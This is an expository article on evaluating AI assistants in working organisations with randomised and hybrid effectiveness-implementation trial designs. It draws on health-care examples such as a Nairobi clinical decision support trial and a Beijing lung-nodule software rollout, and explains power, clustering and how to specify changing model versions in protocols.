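# Field evaluation of AI assistants in working organisations using implementation science trial designs

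## What a field evaluation measures that a benchmark cannot

An AI assistant is software built on a generative model that drafts, advises or acts for a person at work. Doctors use assistants to write notes and suggest diagnoses, and office staff use them to draft email and answer customers. Developers usually test the underlying models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers, and report the share the model gets right. In a field evaluation, researchers study an assistant during ordinary work and record who uses it, how the work changes, what results follow and whether those results last.

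Benchmarks are cheap and easy to repeat, but a benchmark score describes only the model. In a workplace, the outcome also depends on someone opening the assistant, describing the problem, reading the answer and acting on it. Most of the trials that measure this, and most of the methods, come from health care.

### An experiment with 1,298 members of the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much can be lost between a large language model (LLM) and its user. They preregistered the study, recording its design and analysis plan before collecting data, and recruited 1,298 UK adults online between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios of everyday illness and revised each until they agreed on the best next step, chosen from a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors,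 who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain each scenario.

Each participant was then randomly assigned to one of four groups. Three groups each had a chat window connected to a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people was a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, giving 600 responses per group.

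When given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and picked the right next step in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and picked the right next step in fewer than 44.2%. They chose next steps about as well as the control group but were worse at naming conditions.

| Who names at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
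|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model, at some point in a conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant, in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Part of the loss came from what people typed. The researchers read 30 conversations, and in 16 of them the opening message left out necessary information. Two participants described the same terrible headache, stiff neck and sensitivity to light to GPT-4o, which told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. Bean and colleagues treat the pair as evidence of inconsistent models, which is fair, though a doctor would also have asked how the headache started. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the distance between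 a tidy test case and a patient's own account the "preformulation gap", and points out that doctors close it by taking a history. In a classic outpatient study it cites, the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking a history matched the final diagnosis in 66 of 80 new patients.

The rest of the loss came after the model had answered. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of them were correct. Of the conditions that participants put in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, so participants were barely better than chance at picking the correct suggestions.

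Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They scored the models on 236 matching questions from MedQA, a benchmark drawn from medical licensing exams. In several cases, a score above 80% corresponded to a success rate below 20% among human users. They then replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but did poorly on different scenarios than people did. The team added both comparisons after preregistration, so they carry somewhat less weight than the main result.

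This study was not a field evaluation, since the participants were not at work and earned £2.25 each for assessing a hypothetical illness. The models date from 2024 and are far behind current ones. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on benchmarks but thought it unclear whether users would benefit.

Set tasks can also understate a model's ability. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, objected that the test forced the model to choose a letter from A to D and suppressed its clarifying questions. They tested five newer models on 17 scenarios, presented both in an exam format and in the style of a patient's message, and attributed the failures to the format. Their study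 did not involve patients, so it leaves open how people would fare with those models.

### The statistical terms

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the assistant. Keen and skilled staff tend to take up new tools first, so simply comparing users with non-users mixes the effect of the tool with differences between the people. Random assignment removes those differences on average, including ones nobody thought to measure.

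Some people will ignore their assignment. In an intention-to-treat analysis, researchers compare people by the group they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they used the tool. A few participants in the medical experiment did not comply, so Bean and colleagues interpreted their result as the effect of instructing people to use a language model. For an employer, the equivalent is the effect of offering the assistant, which is the part an employer controls. The team also replaced 98 participants because the models failed to respond in time. That exclusion would be harder to defend in a workplace such as a hospital or call centre, where outages are part of the assistant's effect on the working day.

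An odds ratio compares the odds of an event in two groups, where the odds are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 medical students in which 77.5% of diagnoses were correct with a language model and 32.4% without. The odds are 77.5 to 22.5 (3.44) and 32.4 to 67.6 (0.48), which gives a ratio of about 7.2, or 7.0 after statistical adjustment. Odds ratios look larger than the differences behind them. In the experiment with the public, the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. If a third of the people using models succeeded, about 47% of the control group would have too, which is 1.4 times the rate.

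A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a method that captures the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions of a study. The interval for the 1.76 runs from 1.45 to 2.13, which excludes 1, the value that means no difference. The interval for the medical students runs from 3.8 to 14.4, so that trial clearly showed a benefit but estimated its size imprecisely.

Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. The team behind *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) wanted an 80% chance of detecting a 16-point difference between physicians with and without the model. They assumed that scores would vary with a standard deviation of 24 points and accepted a 5% risk of a false alarm. The usual formula for two equal groups gives

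2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (24 ÷ 16)² ≈ 35 physicians per group,

where 1.96 corresponds to the false-alarm risk and 0.84 to the power. They raised the target to 42 to allow for dropouts. Halving the difference to 8 points would have quadrupled the requirement, to about 141 per group, so an evaluator who hopes to detect a modest effect needs a much larger study.

That formula is valid only if every observation is independent, which is rarely true in an organisation. A cluster is a group that researchers randomise or analyse together, such as a clinic, a team or all the patients of one clinician. The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variation in an outcome that lies between clusters. At 0, two patients of the same clinician are no more alike than two patients of different clinicians, and at 1 their outcomes are identical, so the second patient adds no information. Even the experiment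 with the public had small clusters, because most participants answered twice, but its tests treated all 600 responses in a group as independent. Since each person gave at most two answers, the interval around 1.76 would widen to roughly 1.3 to 2.3 in the worst case, whereas clusters of 200 patients per clinician can widen an interval far more.

### Efficacy, effectiveness and implementation

Efficacy is whether a tool works under ideal conditions, and effectiveness is whether it works in ordinary practice. Implementation concerns whether and how people use it. *An introduction to implementation science for the non-specialist* (Bauer, Damschroder and colleagues, 2015) describes how efficacy and effectiveness trials differ in practice. In an efficacy trial, the researchers choose motivated participants with few complicating illnesses and may train staff intensively. In an effectiveness trial,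 the patients resemble those the practice will eventually serve, and staff get only as much training as an ordinary site could provide.

An efficacy trial of an assistant that drafts replies to patients' messages might involve ten volunteer doctors with an engineer on call. To test effectiveness, researchers would give the assistant to every doctor in several busy clinics and measure the time spent on messages. Implementation outcomes include how many doctors ever open a draft and whether they check it before sending. *Hybrid type 1 effectiveness-implementation studies* (Baloh, Landes and colleagues, 2026) calls such outcomes preconditions of effectiveness, since the assistant can't help if nobody opens its drafts.

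Evaluators also have to distinguish the tool from the implementation strategy, which is what an organisation does to get the tool used, such as training staff, sending reminders, giving feedback or having a respected colleague promote it. *Implementation science made too simple* (Curran, 2020) calls the tool "the thing" and the strategy "the stuff we do" to help people use it. Confusing the two leads to bad purchases. If a trial gives clinics an assistant with two days of training and on-site support, and their doctors then finish earlier, it has measured the effect of the whole package. A clinic that buys only the licence has no reason to expect the same result.

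The confusion also makes failures hard to interpret. *Understanding implementation research* (Mash, Nyasulu and colleagues, 2025) lists several reasons why a proven intervention may not work in practice. For example, it may be wrong for the population, managers may have relied on training when the obstacle was something else, or they may have chosen a sound strategy but trained the wrong people. An evaluator who records only the final outcome cannot tell these apart.

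Success in an effectiveness trial is not conclusive either. *Tempering implementation optimism* points out that even these trials often come with extra money, training and monitoring, and that people may behave differently because they know researchers are watching. Bauer and colleagues add that sites seldom keep the extra support after the study ends.

*Bridging the Silos* traces implementation science, the study of how to get proven practices into routine use, to the evidence-based medicine movement of the 1990s, whose supporters argued that good care depends on applying the best research consistently. Research was accumulating faster than clinicians changed their practice. By a widely repeated estimate, a proven practice takes 17 years on average to enter routine care, and by Bauer and colleagues' account only about half ever reach wide use. This mattered most to health systems that had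 to care for a whole population on a fixed budget. The US Department of Veterans Affairs began its Quality Enhancement Research Initiative, one of the oldest programmes in the field, in 1998. The term "implementation science" came into general use in the mid-2000s, according to *The Influence of Health Behavior Theory on Implementation Practice and Science*, and a journal of that name followed in 2006.

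The founders of implementation science worried about proven practices that nobody used, but AI assistants often spread through an organisation before anyone has shown that they help. This is a reason to study their effect and uptake together, as researchers do in hybrid studies.

### What a randomised field trial can establish

A randomised field trial can estimate, within a stated range, how much offering one assistant in one workflow changed one outcome, compared with whatever the other group was doing. An accuracy test cannot measure that effect. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) make the general point in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that a system may predict outcomes accurately without its use improving them, because improvement depends on how people and institutions respond.

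The same dependence limits how far a result generalises. The medical students gained a great deal from using a language model, while the members of the public gained nothing. The students had clinical training, nearly all had used such models before, and they worked on different cases. The two results do not contradict each other, but a hospital could not use either to predict what its nurses will do with next year's version.

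Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, raise two further difficulties. The person who receives the help is often not the person whose outcome matters. A physician sees the alert, for example, but the purpose is a healthier patient. If a trial finds no benefit, the tool may therefore be delivering good advice badly. People also change as they get used to a tool, and only 51 of the 274 trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed dealt with this. A trial's average effect can hide a benefit that is growing or has already gone, and it does not show which individuals gained.

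### The decisions an evaluator must take

An evaluator has to answer these questions, roughly in this order, and should preregister the answers before any participant receives the assistant.

1. Is the main uncertainty about the assistant's effect or about how to get it used?
2. Which assistant, in which version and at which point in the work, will staff receive? What will the comparison group use, and what training and support come with the assistant?
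3. What is the main outcome, whose outcome is it, and what is the smallest change that would matter to the organisation? The sample size follows from this.
4. Which records will show who used the assistant, how often, and whether they used it as planned?
5. Will chance assign individual tasks, people, teams or whole sites? Colleagues share habits and sometimes logins, so the smallest unit is not always the safest.
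6. Will half the groups go without the assistant until the end, or will all of them receive it in random order, as in a stepped-wedge trial?
7. How long will measurement continue, and will it go on after the research team's support has ended?
8. What result would lead the organisation to keep the assistant, change it or withdraw it? The managers who will make that choice should agree on the answer before they see any data.

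## Choosing between questions of effect and questions of implementation

Organisations often do not know whether an assistant helps or how to get staff to use it. In 2012 Geoffrey Curran and colleagues proposed studying both questions in the same trial. They sorted such trials into three types according to the priority given to each question.

### The three hybrid types

In a hybrid type 1 study, researchers mainly test whether the tool works, but they also gather information about its implementation. *Practical application of hybrid effectiveness–implementation studies for intervention research* (Handley, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) gives a workplace example, a trial of exercise sessions for firefighters. The main outcome was working time lost to back pain, and the researchers also used exercise logs, questionnaires and focus groups to find out what helped or hindered the sessions.

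A type 3 study mainly tests whether an implementation strategy works. Typically every site has the tool, and researchers compare ways of supporting its use. The main outcome is a measure such as the share of staff who adopt the tool. Researchers also track results for patients or customers as a secondary outcome.

In a type 2 study, both questions are primary, and each usually has its own main outcome. Handley and colleagues describe a trial in which staff at 39 community organisations serving people with HIV learned to give a short counselling session about drug and alcohol use. Some organisations also received outside facilitators, local champions and regular team meetings. The researchers measured how well staff delivered the sessions and whether clients' problems with drugs and alcohol declined.

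*Reflections on 10 years of effectiveness-implementation hybrid studies* (Curran, Landes and colleagues, 2022) replaced the original term "hybrid design" with "hybrid study". The 2012 paper had dealt only with trials, and people at Curran and colleagues' workshops kept asking whether they could use the types without one. They could, because the type determines only a study's aims and, through them, the outcomes to measure. Researchers must still decide how to make the comparison, for instance by randomising people or clinics, or by comparing results before and after. The 2022 paper therefore recommends stating both the type and the research design, since readers can't tell from the label "type 2" alone whether a study's results will be able to show cause and effect.

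### Four questions for choosing a type

The 2022 paper also offers four questions for choosing between the types, which grew out of its authors' consultations with other researchers.

| Question | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How strong is the evidence that the tool works? | Weak or mixed | Weak or mixed, with known barriers; or strong, with some adaptation needed | Strong |
| How much must the tool change for this setting or these users? | A lot | Somewhat | Little or not at all |
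| How much do the researchers know about what helps or hinders its use? | Little | Enough to choose strategies | Enough to choose strategies |
| Are the implementation strategies ready to evaluate? | No | Yes | Yes |

The answers to these questions can conflict, and Curran and colleagues intend the questions as prompts for judgement. The fourth, whether a strategy is ready to evaluate, is the most open to interpretation. Ideally, researchers develop a strategy with the people who will use it and match it to barriers they have already found. In practice, a strategy counts as ready once someone has chosen it and decided to evaluate it, perhaps because managers are in a hurry.

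In a type 1 study, the research team may deliver the tool and the support itself. In type 2 and type 3 studies, an ordinary site should be able to carry out the implementation strategy. The Department of Veterans Affairs funds type 3 studies only if local sites deliver and pay for the intervention themselves. For an AI assistant in a hospital, this would mean that the hospital's own help desk answers support calls, without engineers on loan from the vendor.

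### Three assistants

AI note-takers, also called scribes, listen to a consultation and draft the medical record. If several trials in similar clinics have found that one saves doctors time, a hospital that wants to save time should run a type 3 study. The hospital would give the note-taker to every clinic and compare ways of introducing it, such as a short training video with or without coaching from a colleague. The main outcome would be the share of consultations in which doctors use the note-taker, and documentation time would be secondary.

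That choice depends on what the earlier trials measured. *The Impact of AI Scribes on Streamlining Clinical Documentation* (2025), a systematic review, found that scribes may reduce documentation time but that evidence about patient outcomes was limited and inconsistent. A hospital buying a scribe to improve patients' health would therefore still need a type 1 trial. The choice can also depend on the setting. According to *Optimizing clinical documentation in virtual hospitals* (2026), the evidence comes from physical clinics, and the effect in hospitals that treat patients remotely is unclear. The need to adapt a scribe to such a hospital suggests a type 2 trial.

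Researchers know a fair amount about the barriers. *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting* (2026) describes a university health system where doctors had to watch an 11-minute video before they could use the scribe, and needed an iPhone or iPad to run it. *Navigating Collective Bargaining Barriers to the Implementation of AI Scribe Technology* (Wright, Seaters and DeLemos, 2026) describes another university health system, in California, where managers had to notify the labour unions and meet with them. A training-only strategy would not address a missing device or a union's objection.

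An assistant that suggests diagnoses and treatments but has not been tried with real patients should be tested in a type 1 study, even if its benchmark scores are high. It will probably need changes to fit local guidelines and the drugs in stock, and nobody knows yet why clinicians might ignore it. The trial should therefore have a clinical main outcome and also record when clinicians open the advice, when they reject it and why. These records would show the barriers to use, which researchers need to know before running a type 2 or 3 study.

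A general office assistant is the hardest case because it drafts, summarises and searches, so it has no single purpose. Evidence that it speeds up replies to customers is weak evidence of its value to the legal department, and each team will adapt it to its own work. Both facts favour type 1. However, the employer has often already bought the licences and planned the training, and much of the benefit depends on whether the training shows people what to use the assistant for. Curran and colleagues describe a similar situation in public health, where ordinary staff often deliver a programme from its first evaluation, which makes the programme and the strategy hard to separate. Many of those evaluations start at type 2.

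Type 2 is the better choice here too, provided the employer first picks one or two tasks and defines success for each. If managers cannot say what would stop people from using the assistant for those tasks, they should begin with type 1.

### When a hybrid study is the wrong choice

If no one has established that a tool is safe, even a type 1 study may be premature. Types 2 and 3 certainly are, because a successful implementation strategy would expose more people to any harm the tool causes. *Brief cognitive behavioral therapy in primary care*, the protocol of an early type 2 trial, sets the minimum at "indirect evidence" that the intervention works, such as results from a different group of patients.

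At the other extreme, some interventions need no further test of effectiveness. Curran and colleagues give the example of a vaccine that has worked across many populations. Researchers can then study the implementation strategy alone and save the cost of measuring health outcomes. A study that only explores barriers does not need to be a hybrid either. If staff already use a tool routinely, *Hybrid effectiveness-implementation study designs in sports injury prevention research* advises monitoring its continued use. AI assistants will seldom qualify for these exemptions while vendors keep changing the assistants, since evidence about an earlier version may not apply to the current one.

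An evaluator who relies on a small safety check should know how much it rules out. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, introduced an assistant called AI Consult in February 2024 and audited 100 randomly chosen cases. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that one case had too little documentation to judge and that none of the other 99 responses was unsafe. That result is still compatible with a true rate of unsafe responses of up to about 3%. Penda handles about 400,000 visits a year, so if the assistant responded once at each visit, that rate would mean about 12,000 unsafe responses a year. The audit was a reasonable basis for a closely monitored trial, but it would have been a poor basis for a campaign to maximise use everywhere. Penda did monitor its trial, reviewing every safety report that staff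 filed.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

Clinicians had to click a button to get advice from the first version of AI Consult. They used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. Penda rebuilt it to run automatically in the medical record. Whenever a clinician finished a section such as the patient's history, the diagnosis or the prescription, GPT-4o reviewed the record and returned a colour. Green meant no concern, yellow offered optional advice, and red opened a warning that the clinician had to acknowledge but could disregard.

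From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The analysis covered 20,589 visits to 57 clinicians with AI Consult and 18,990 visits to 49 clinicians without it. For the second group, the software ran invisibly and logged the warnings it would have given. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the assistant, looked for errors in the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits.

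During the first month, clinicians received training but no further encouragement. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red warning still unresolved, which it called the "left in red" rate. At the start this was 35–40% in both groups, so the warnings were changing little. From 1 March, Penda made a deliberate effort to raise use:

- A respected colleague at each clinic explained the tool and coached others, and training sessions went through real cases in which a warning had improved care.
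- Managers coached clinicians to write their notes during the visit. Some had been writing them after the patient had already gone to collect the medicine, too late for a warning to help.
- Each clinician saw their own left-in-red rate and how it ranked against their peers'. Penda publicly recognised clinicians and clinics that did well.

The left-in-red rate among clinicians with AI Consult fell to 20%, while the comparison group's rate stayed at about 40%. The table shows how many fewer errors the AI Consult group made than the comparison group, before and after the effort began. The error rates in the last column are calculated from the relative and absolute reductions that Korom and colleagues published.

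| Type of error | Reduction before the effort (95% interval) | Reduction during the effort (95% interval) | Error rate during the effort, without and with AI Consult |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) | 28% and 19% |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) | 35% and 31% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) | 35% and 29% |
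| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) | 57% and 50% |

Korom and colleagues regard the larger reductions in the second period as evidence for the value of active deployment. They probably are, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Comparing the two periods directly, using the published intervals, gives p-values of roughly 0.04 for history-taking, 0.07 for treatment and 0.18 for diagnosis, where a p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real difference. For the choice of tests, the reduction was slightly smaller in the second period.

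Other things also changed between the periods. During the first month, Penda found that AI Consult responded too slowly to be useful and re-engineered it to answer in under three seconds on average. Penda also revised the prompts to stop unhelpful warnings. Early on, red warnings did not always appear. By March, the clinicians had also had more practice. No group received the repaired software without the coaching, so the study cannot separate the effects of the repairs from those of the coaching.

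The history-taking result is also uncertain because the physicians judged written records. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, and the gap widened when the coaching began, so some of the improvement may reflect better note-keeping rather than better questions to patients. Visits in the AI Consult group also took more of the clinician's time, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0. Follow-up calls showed no clear difference in how patients felt, which was a question for the later randomised trial of AI Consult. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

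The main comparison is still strong because access to the assistant was randomly assigned. It shows that AI Consult and Penda's support for it together reduced errors in the records. A clinic network that installs similar software with a single training session should expect results closer to those of the first month.

### Lung-nodule software in Beijing

Penda found its barriers by watching a rollout go wrong, whereas Liao, Tian and colleagues (2026) started from the barriers in *Integrated Implementation Strategies to Promote the Use of AI-Assisted Diagnostic Software*. Their software marks possible nodules on chest scans and scores the risk of cancer. It analyses images, so it is not an assistant as defined earlier, but the way they planned its introduction would work equally well for one.

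Through interviews and two rounds of ranking, the team had identified five main barriers to using such software in China. One was that large hospitals had adopted it, although it performed poorly on the complex cases they treat. Two others were the lack of a referral network between small and large hospitals and the lack of certified security for sharing data. The team matched each barrier to candidates from a standard catalogue of 73 implementation strategies. A group of 27 clinicians, administrators, IT specialists and vendors then discussed which strategies were realistic. The candidates for the security problem included financial incentives, which the group rejected because outside regulators control certification and paying staff would not change that. The group chose instead to work with an established data-transfer platform.

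The resulting plan moved the software to a smaller rehabilitation hospital, which would refer doubtful cases to a large hospital. Referred patients paid no registration fee at the large hospital, and a coordination team helped them make appointments. Doctors at the two hospitals were to exchange scans and final diagnoses through the data-transfer tool. After three months of preparation, the study team collected data from December 2024 to the start of March 2025 and compared them with data from the same months a year earlier. They used RE-AIM, a framework covering reach, effectiveness, adoption, implementation and maintenance, but did not measure maintenance.

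The software analysed 1,105 of 1,291 eligible scans (85.6%). The share of patients with a detected nodule rose from 32.4% to 65.2%, and the average time to a finished report fell from 30.4 to 24.1 minutes. Of the 33 patients who met the criteria for referral, 25 agreed to it and 22 (two-thirds) reached the large hospital.

The data-transfer tool did much worse. Only 7 of the 25 referral records were complete. Five of the nine respiratory physicians at the smaller hospital called the tool a substantial burden, and only four looked up the final diagnoses of the patients they had referred. The nodule software ran inside the hospital's existing imaging system, and 14 of 15 doctors said it did not disrupt their work. The transfer tool required them to open a separate web page and enter the data by hand. If Liao and colleagues had measured only nodule detection, they would have missed this problem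 with their own implementation strategy.

Their evidence for effectiveness is much weaker than Penda's. The study involved one small hospital and had no concurrent comparison group. The hospital introduced the software, the training and the referral system together, so any of them, or anything else that happened that year, could have contributed to the change. Finding twice as many nodules is also not a benefit in itself. Only 33 patients met the criteria for referral, and the outcomes did not include cancer diagnoses.

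### Objections to the hybrid types

Kemp, Wagenaar and Haroz (2019), in *Expanding Hybrid Studies for Implementation Research*, object that type 1 is ambiguous. Its secondary aim can be to understand the context, for example by asking nurses why they ignore an assistant. It can also be to assess a particular strategy, for example by checking how many nurses completed the training and whether they then used the assistant. These aims require different data, yet both studies would be labelled type 1. Kemp and colleagues propose a notation of sixteen types for recording whether a study deals with the intervention, the strategy, the context or some mixture, and which of them comes first.

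Curran and colleagues concede that the three types are shorthand for points on a continuum. They recommend that researchers name their main and secondary outcomes and explain why they did not choose another type. This is enough for most organisations, because one sentence stating the secondary question removes the ambiguity, and sixteen labels would be hard to remember.

The main complaint about type 2 trials is that they need enough statistical power for two questions. A study with an 80% chance of detecting an effect on errors and an 80% chance of detecting an effect on use has a 64% chance of detecting both, if the two results are independent. Raising each chance to 90% raises the chance of detecting both to 81%. This requires about a third more clusters, because (1.96 + 0.84)² = 7.84 in the sample-size formula becomes (1.96 + 1.28)² = 10.5. A trial with 28 clinics would need nine or ten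 more.

The choice of statistical test can reduce the sample that a hybrid type 2 trial needs. *Power and Sample Size Calculations for Cluster Randomized Hybrid Type 2 Effectiveness-Implementation Studies* (Owen, Curran and colleagues, 2024) sets out five methods for planning such a trial, and *A comparison of methods for designing hybrid type 2 cluster-randomized trials* (Owen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares their power in 45,000 scenarios. Power was generally low when the trial had to show an effect on both the effectiveness and the implementation outcome, and also under the most popular method, which tests each outcome separately against a stricter threshold. Tests that combine the two outcomes did better. A single weighted test tended to be the most powerful when the two effects were equal, and a joint test for an effect on either outcome when they were unequal.

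The combined tests have more power because they answer an easier question, whether there was an effect on at least one outcome. That may be enough for a researcher, but a hospital that learns only that its programme changed errors, use or both cannot tell whether to keep paying for the software or for the coaches. An evaluator who needs both answers should either accept the larger study or make one question a secondary aim.

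Treating the question of strategy as secondary is consistent with the original idea of type 2 studies. The 2012 list of aims, which *Using a continuum of hybrid effectiveness-implementation studies* reprints, required type 2 researchers only to determine the strategy's "feasibility and potential utility". Curran and colleagues observe that most type 2 studies take one of two forms. In one, researchers randomise individuals and apply the strategy throughout, which makes the study a pilot of the strategy. In the other, they introduce the tool and the strategy together and compare results before and after. The Nairobi study resembles the first form and the Beijing study the second, although neither team called its study type 2. Both teams learned a good deal about their strategies but could not estimate how much the strategies contributed.

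That problem lies in the comparison group, so adding more clinics would not have solved it. People without the assistant cannot use it, so comparing them with people who have both the assistant and a coach does not show what effect the coach had. A trial can measure the effect of coaching only if both groups have the assistant.

It is then hard to decide what the less supported group should receive. *Design and management considerations for control groups in hybrid effectiveness-implementation trials* (Jurczuk, Thakar and colleagues, 2023) reviews 45 type 3 trials. In 17 of them, both groups received the same basic support and one received something extra. In 26, the groups received different support or one received none. The other two fitted neither pattern. In their own trial of a set of practices to prevent injuries in childbirth, the team gave all 20 maternity units a toolkit and half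 of them an experienced outside facilitator as well. Some units with a facilitator never used the help, while some without one asked the research team for more support. Both behaviours shrink the difference the trial was meant to measure.

Researchers can limit the damage by deciding in advance what help the less supported group may request and logging all the help each site receives. Jurczuk and colleagues also ask whether there is real doubt that the extra support works. If there isn't, withholding that support from half the sites is hard to justify.

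A trial of software that helps US community clinics enrol patients in health insurance separated the question of whether the software worked from the question of how to support its use. To measure the effect of adding a facilitator, the researchers randomly assigned 23 clinics to receive either written materials alone or the materials plus a facilitator who trained staff on site. To find out whether the software worked, they compared these clinics with 23 similar ones outside the trial. This second comparison is weaker because the clinics were not randomly assigned to be in or outside the trial. An organisation with enough sites could strengthen it by randomly assigning them to three groups: no assistant, the assistant with basic training, and the assistant with training and coaching.

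## Defining the assistant under test when its maker can change it

A comparison between staff with an assistant and staff without one assumes that everyone in the first group has the same assistant. This assumption usually holds in drug trials, since a tablet taken in June is the same as one taken in March. But an AI assistant usually runs on the computers of its vendor, who can replace the model, rewrite its instructions or tighten its safety filters overnight, often without telling the customer.

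For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who run trials of how access to a language model changes what people can do. They sorted the difficulties the researchers reported into nine groups and judged that only one, a tool that changes during the study, was specific to language models. One researcher was planning a cybersecurity study with a model that could run code and install software. The model then began to refuse more requests, though its name stayed the same, and the team could no longer get the earlier version.

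### What the protocol should specify

A trial protocol describes what the researchers will do in enough detail for others to judge the plan and repeat it, so it has to do more than name the product. Penda Health made AI Consult faster and revised its prompts while studying it, and a protocol that named only GPT-4o would not have recorded either change.

SPIRIT is a general checklist for trial protocols, and CONSORT is one for reports of finished trials. Both have extensions for AI. *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Cruz Rivera, Liu and colleagues, 2020) sets out SPIRIT-AI, which adds 15 items to the protocol checklist. The table matches each part of an assistant to the closest of those items.

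| Part of the assistant | What to write down | Nearest SPIRIT-AI item |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The provider's exact name and date for the model, and whether the provider can change it under the same name | 11a(i) |
| System prompt | The full text of the standing instructions that the model receives before any user's message | None |
| Settings | How much randomness the answers contain, which tools (such as web search) are on, and which safety filters apply | None |
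| Data | Which records, recordings or messages the model receives, and what happens when they are missing or unusable | 10(ii), 11a(ii), 11a(iii) |
| Trigger | Whether a person opens the assistant or it starts by itself, and at what point in the work | 6a(i), in part |
| Users and output | What the assistant produces, who sees it and what training they need | 11a(iv), 11a(v), 11a(vi) |
| Authority | How the output feeds into decisions, and what the assistant may do before a person approves it | 11a(vi) |
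| Local changes | Which parts a site may alter, who must agree and where staff record the change | 9 |

The gaps in the last column reflect the checklist's age. Only seven trials of medical AI had published results when work on SPIRIT-AI began. The experts who wrote it discussed systems that keep learning from new data, but left them out because health care had no concrete examples yet. But they warned that even small software changes could affect safety, and urged teams to document every change by version number. *SPIRIT 2025 Statement* (2025) and *CONSORT 2025 statement* have since updated the general checklists. An evaluator should use the current checklists and add the AI items, whose numbers still follow the older lists.

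The assistant's authority to act needs the most careful definition. An assistant that drafts an email and one that sends it are different interventions, even if they run on the same model with the same prompt. SPIRIT-AI includes the example of a system that adjusts a drug infusion by itself, but most of its examples are scores and classifications that a clinician reads. A protocol for a current assistant should list every action it can take and mark the ones that need a person's approval.

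Item 9 covers changes that a site makes to adapt the software to its setting, such as further training of the model on local data. Sites will make changes whether or not the protocol allows them, so it helps to specify which ones they may make. A clinic might choose its own note headings while the system prompt and the approval rule stay the same at every site. Item 22 requires a plan for finding and analysing the assistant's errors, or a reason for not having one. Cruz Rivera and colleagues count a failure to produce any output as an error, so the plan should cover outages as well as wrong answers.

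Published trials seldom give all this information. Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, checked 74 reports of medical trials against CONSORT-AI. Only 17 (23%) fully met the item on versions. To meet it, a report also had to state whether earlier studies had used the same version and whether the version changed during the trial, so the figure makes the reporting look worse than it is. The reviewers could identify the model family in all but two reports. They found the system prompt in only 20 (27%), but teams that used an off-the-shelf chatbot may not have been able to see it, and a protocol should state when that is the case.

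None of the reports fully explained how the team handled poor-quality input. Ko and colleagues attribute this largely to the checklist, which is written for inputs such as scans, whose quality researchers can measure in advance. Chatbot users create the input as they go, so following the existing checklist more closely would not close every gap. The nine reports that cited CONSORT-AI were better overall than the rest, but no better at reporting versions.

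### The 33 guidelines for AI evaluation trials

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes 33 guidelines for trials that randomly assign some people access to AI. No guideline is devoted solely to model versions, but the accompanying text recommends "pinning" the version, which means keeping it the same for participants throughout the trial. Guideline 29 adds that researchers should test how sensitive their results are to changes in the AI system during the study, for example by repeating the main analysis using only data from before a major update.

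Under Guideline 14, the comparison group should get the same screens with the AI features switched off. Otherwise, the effect of a tidier layout could be credited to the AI. This is good advice for a study of what the model contributes. But an employer buys the layout along with the model, so a field evaluation can reasonably compare the whole product with current practice, as long as its conclusion is about the whole product. Penda's design fell between these two approaches, because it ran an invisible version of AI Consult for the comparison group.

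Under guideline 13, researchers should measure use from logs and define compliance in advance, for example as using the assistant for more than 80% of tasks. The main analysis should use intention to treat. A secondary analysis can estimate the effect on people who use the assistant because they were offered it, by dividing the effect of the offer by the difference between the groups in the share of people who use it. If the offer saves an average of 6 minutes a day, and 60% of the staff offered the assistant use it while nobody in the comparison group does, the saving per user is 6 ÷ 0.6 = 10 minutes. This estimate is valid only if the offer has no effect on people who don't take it up.

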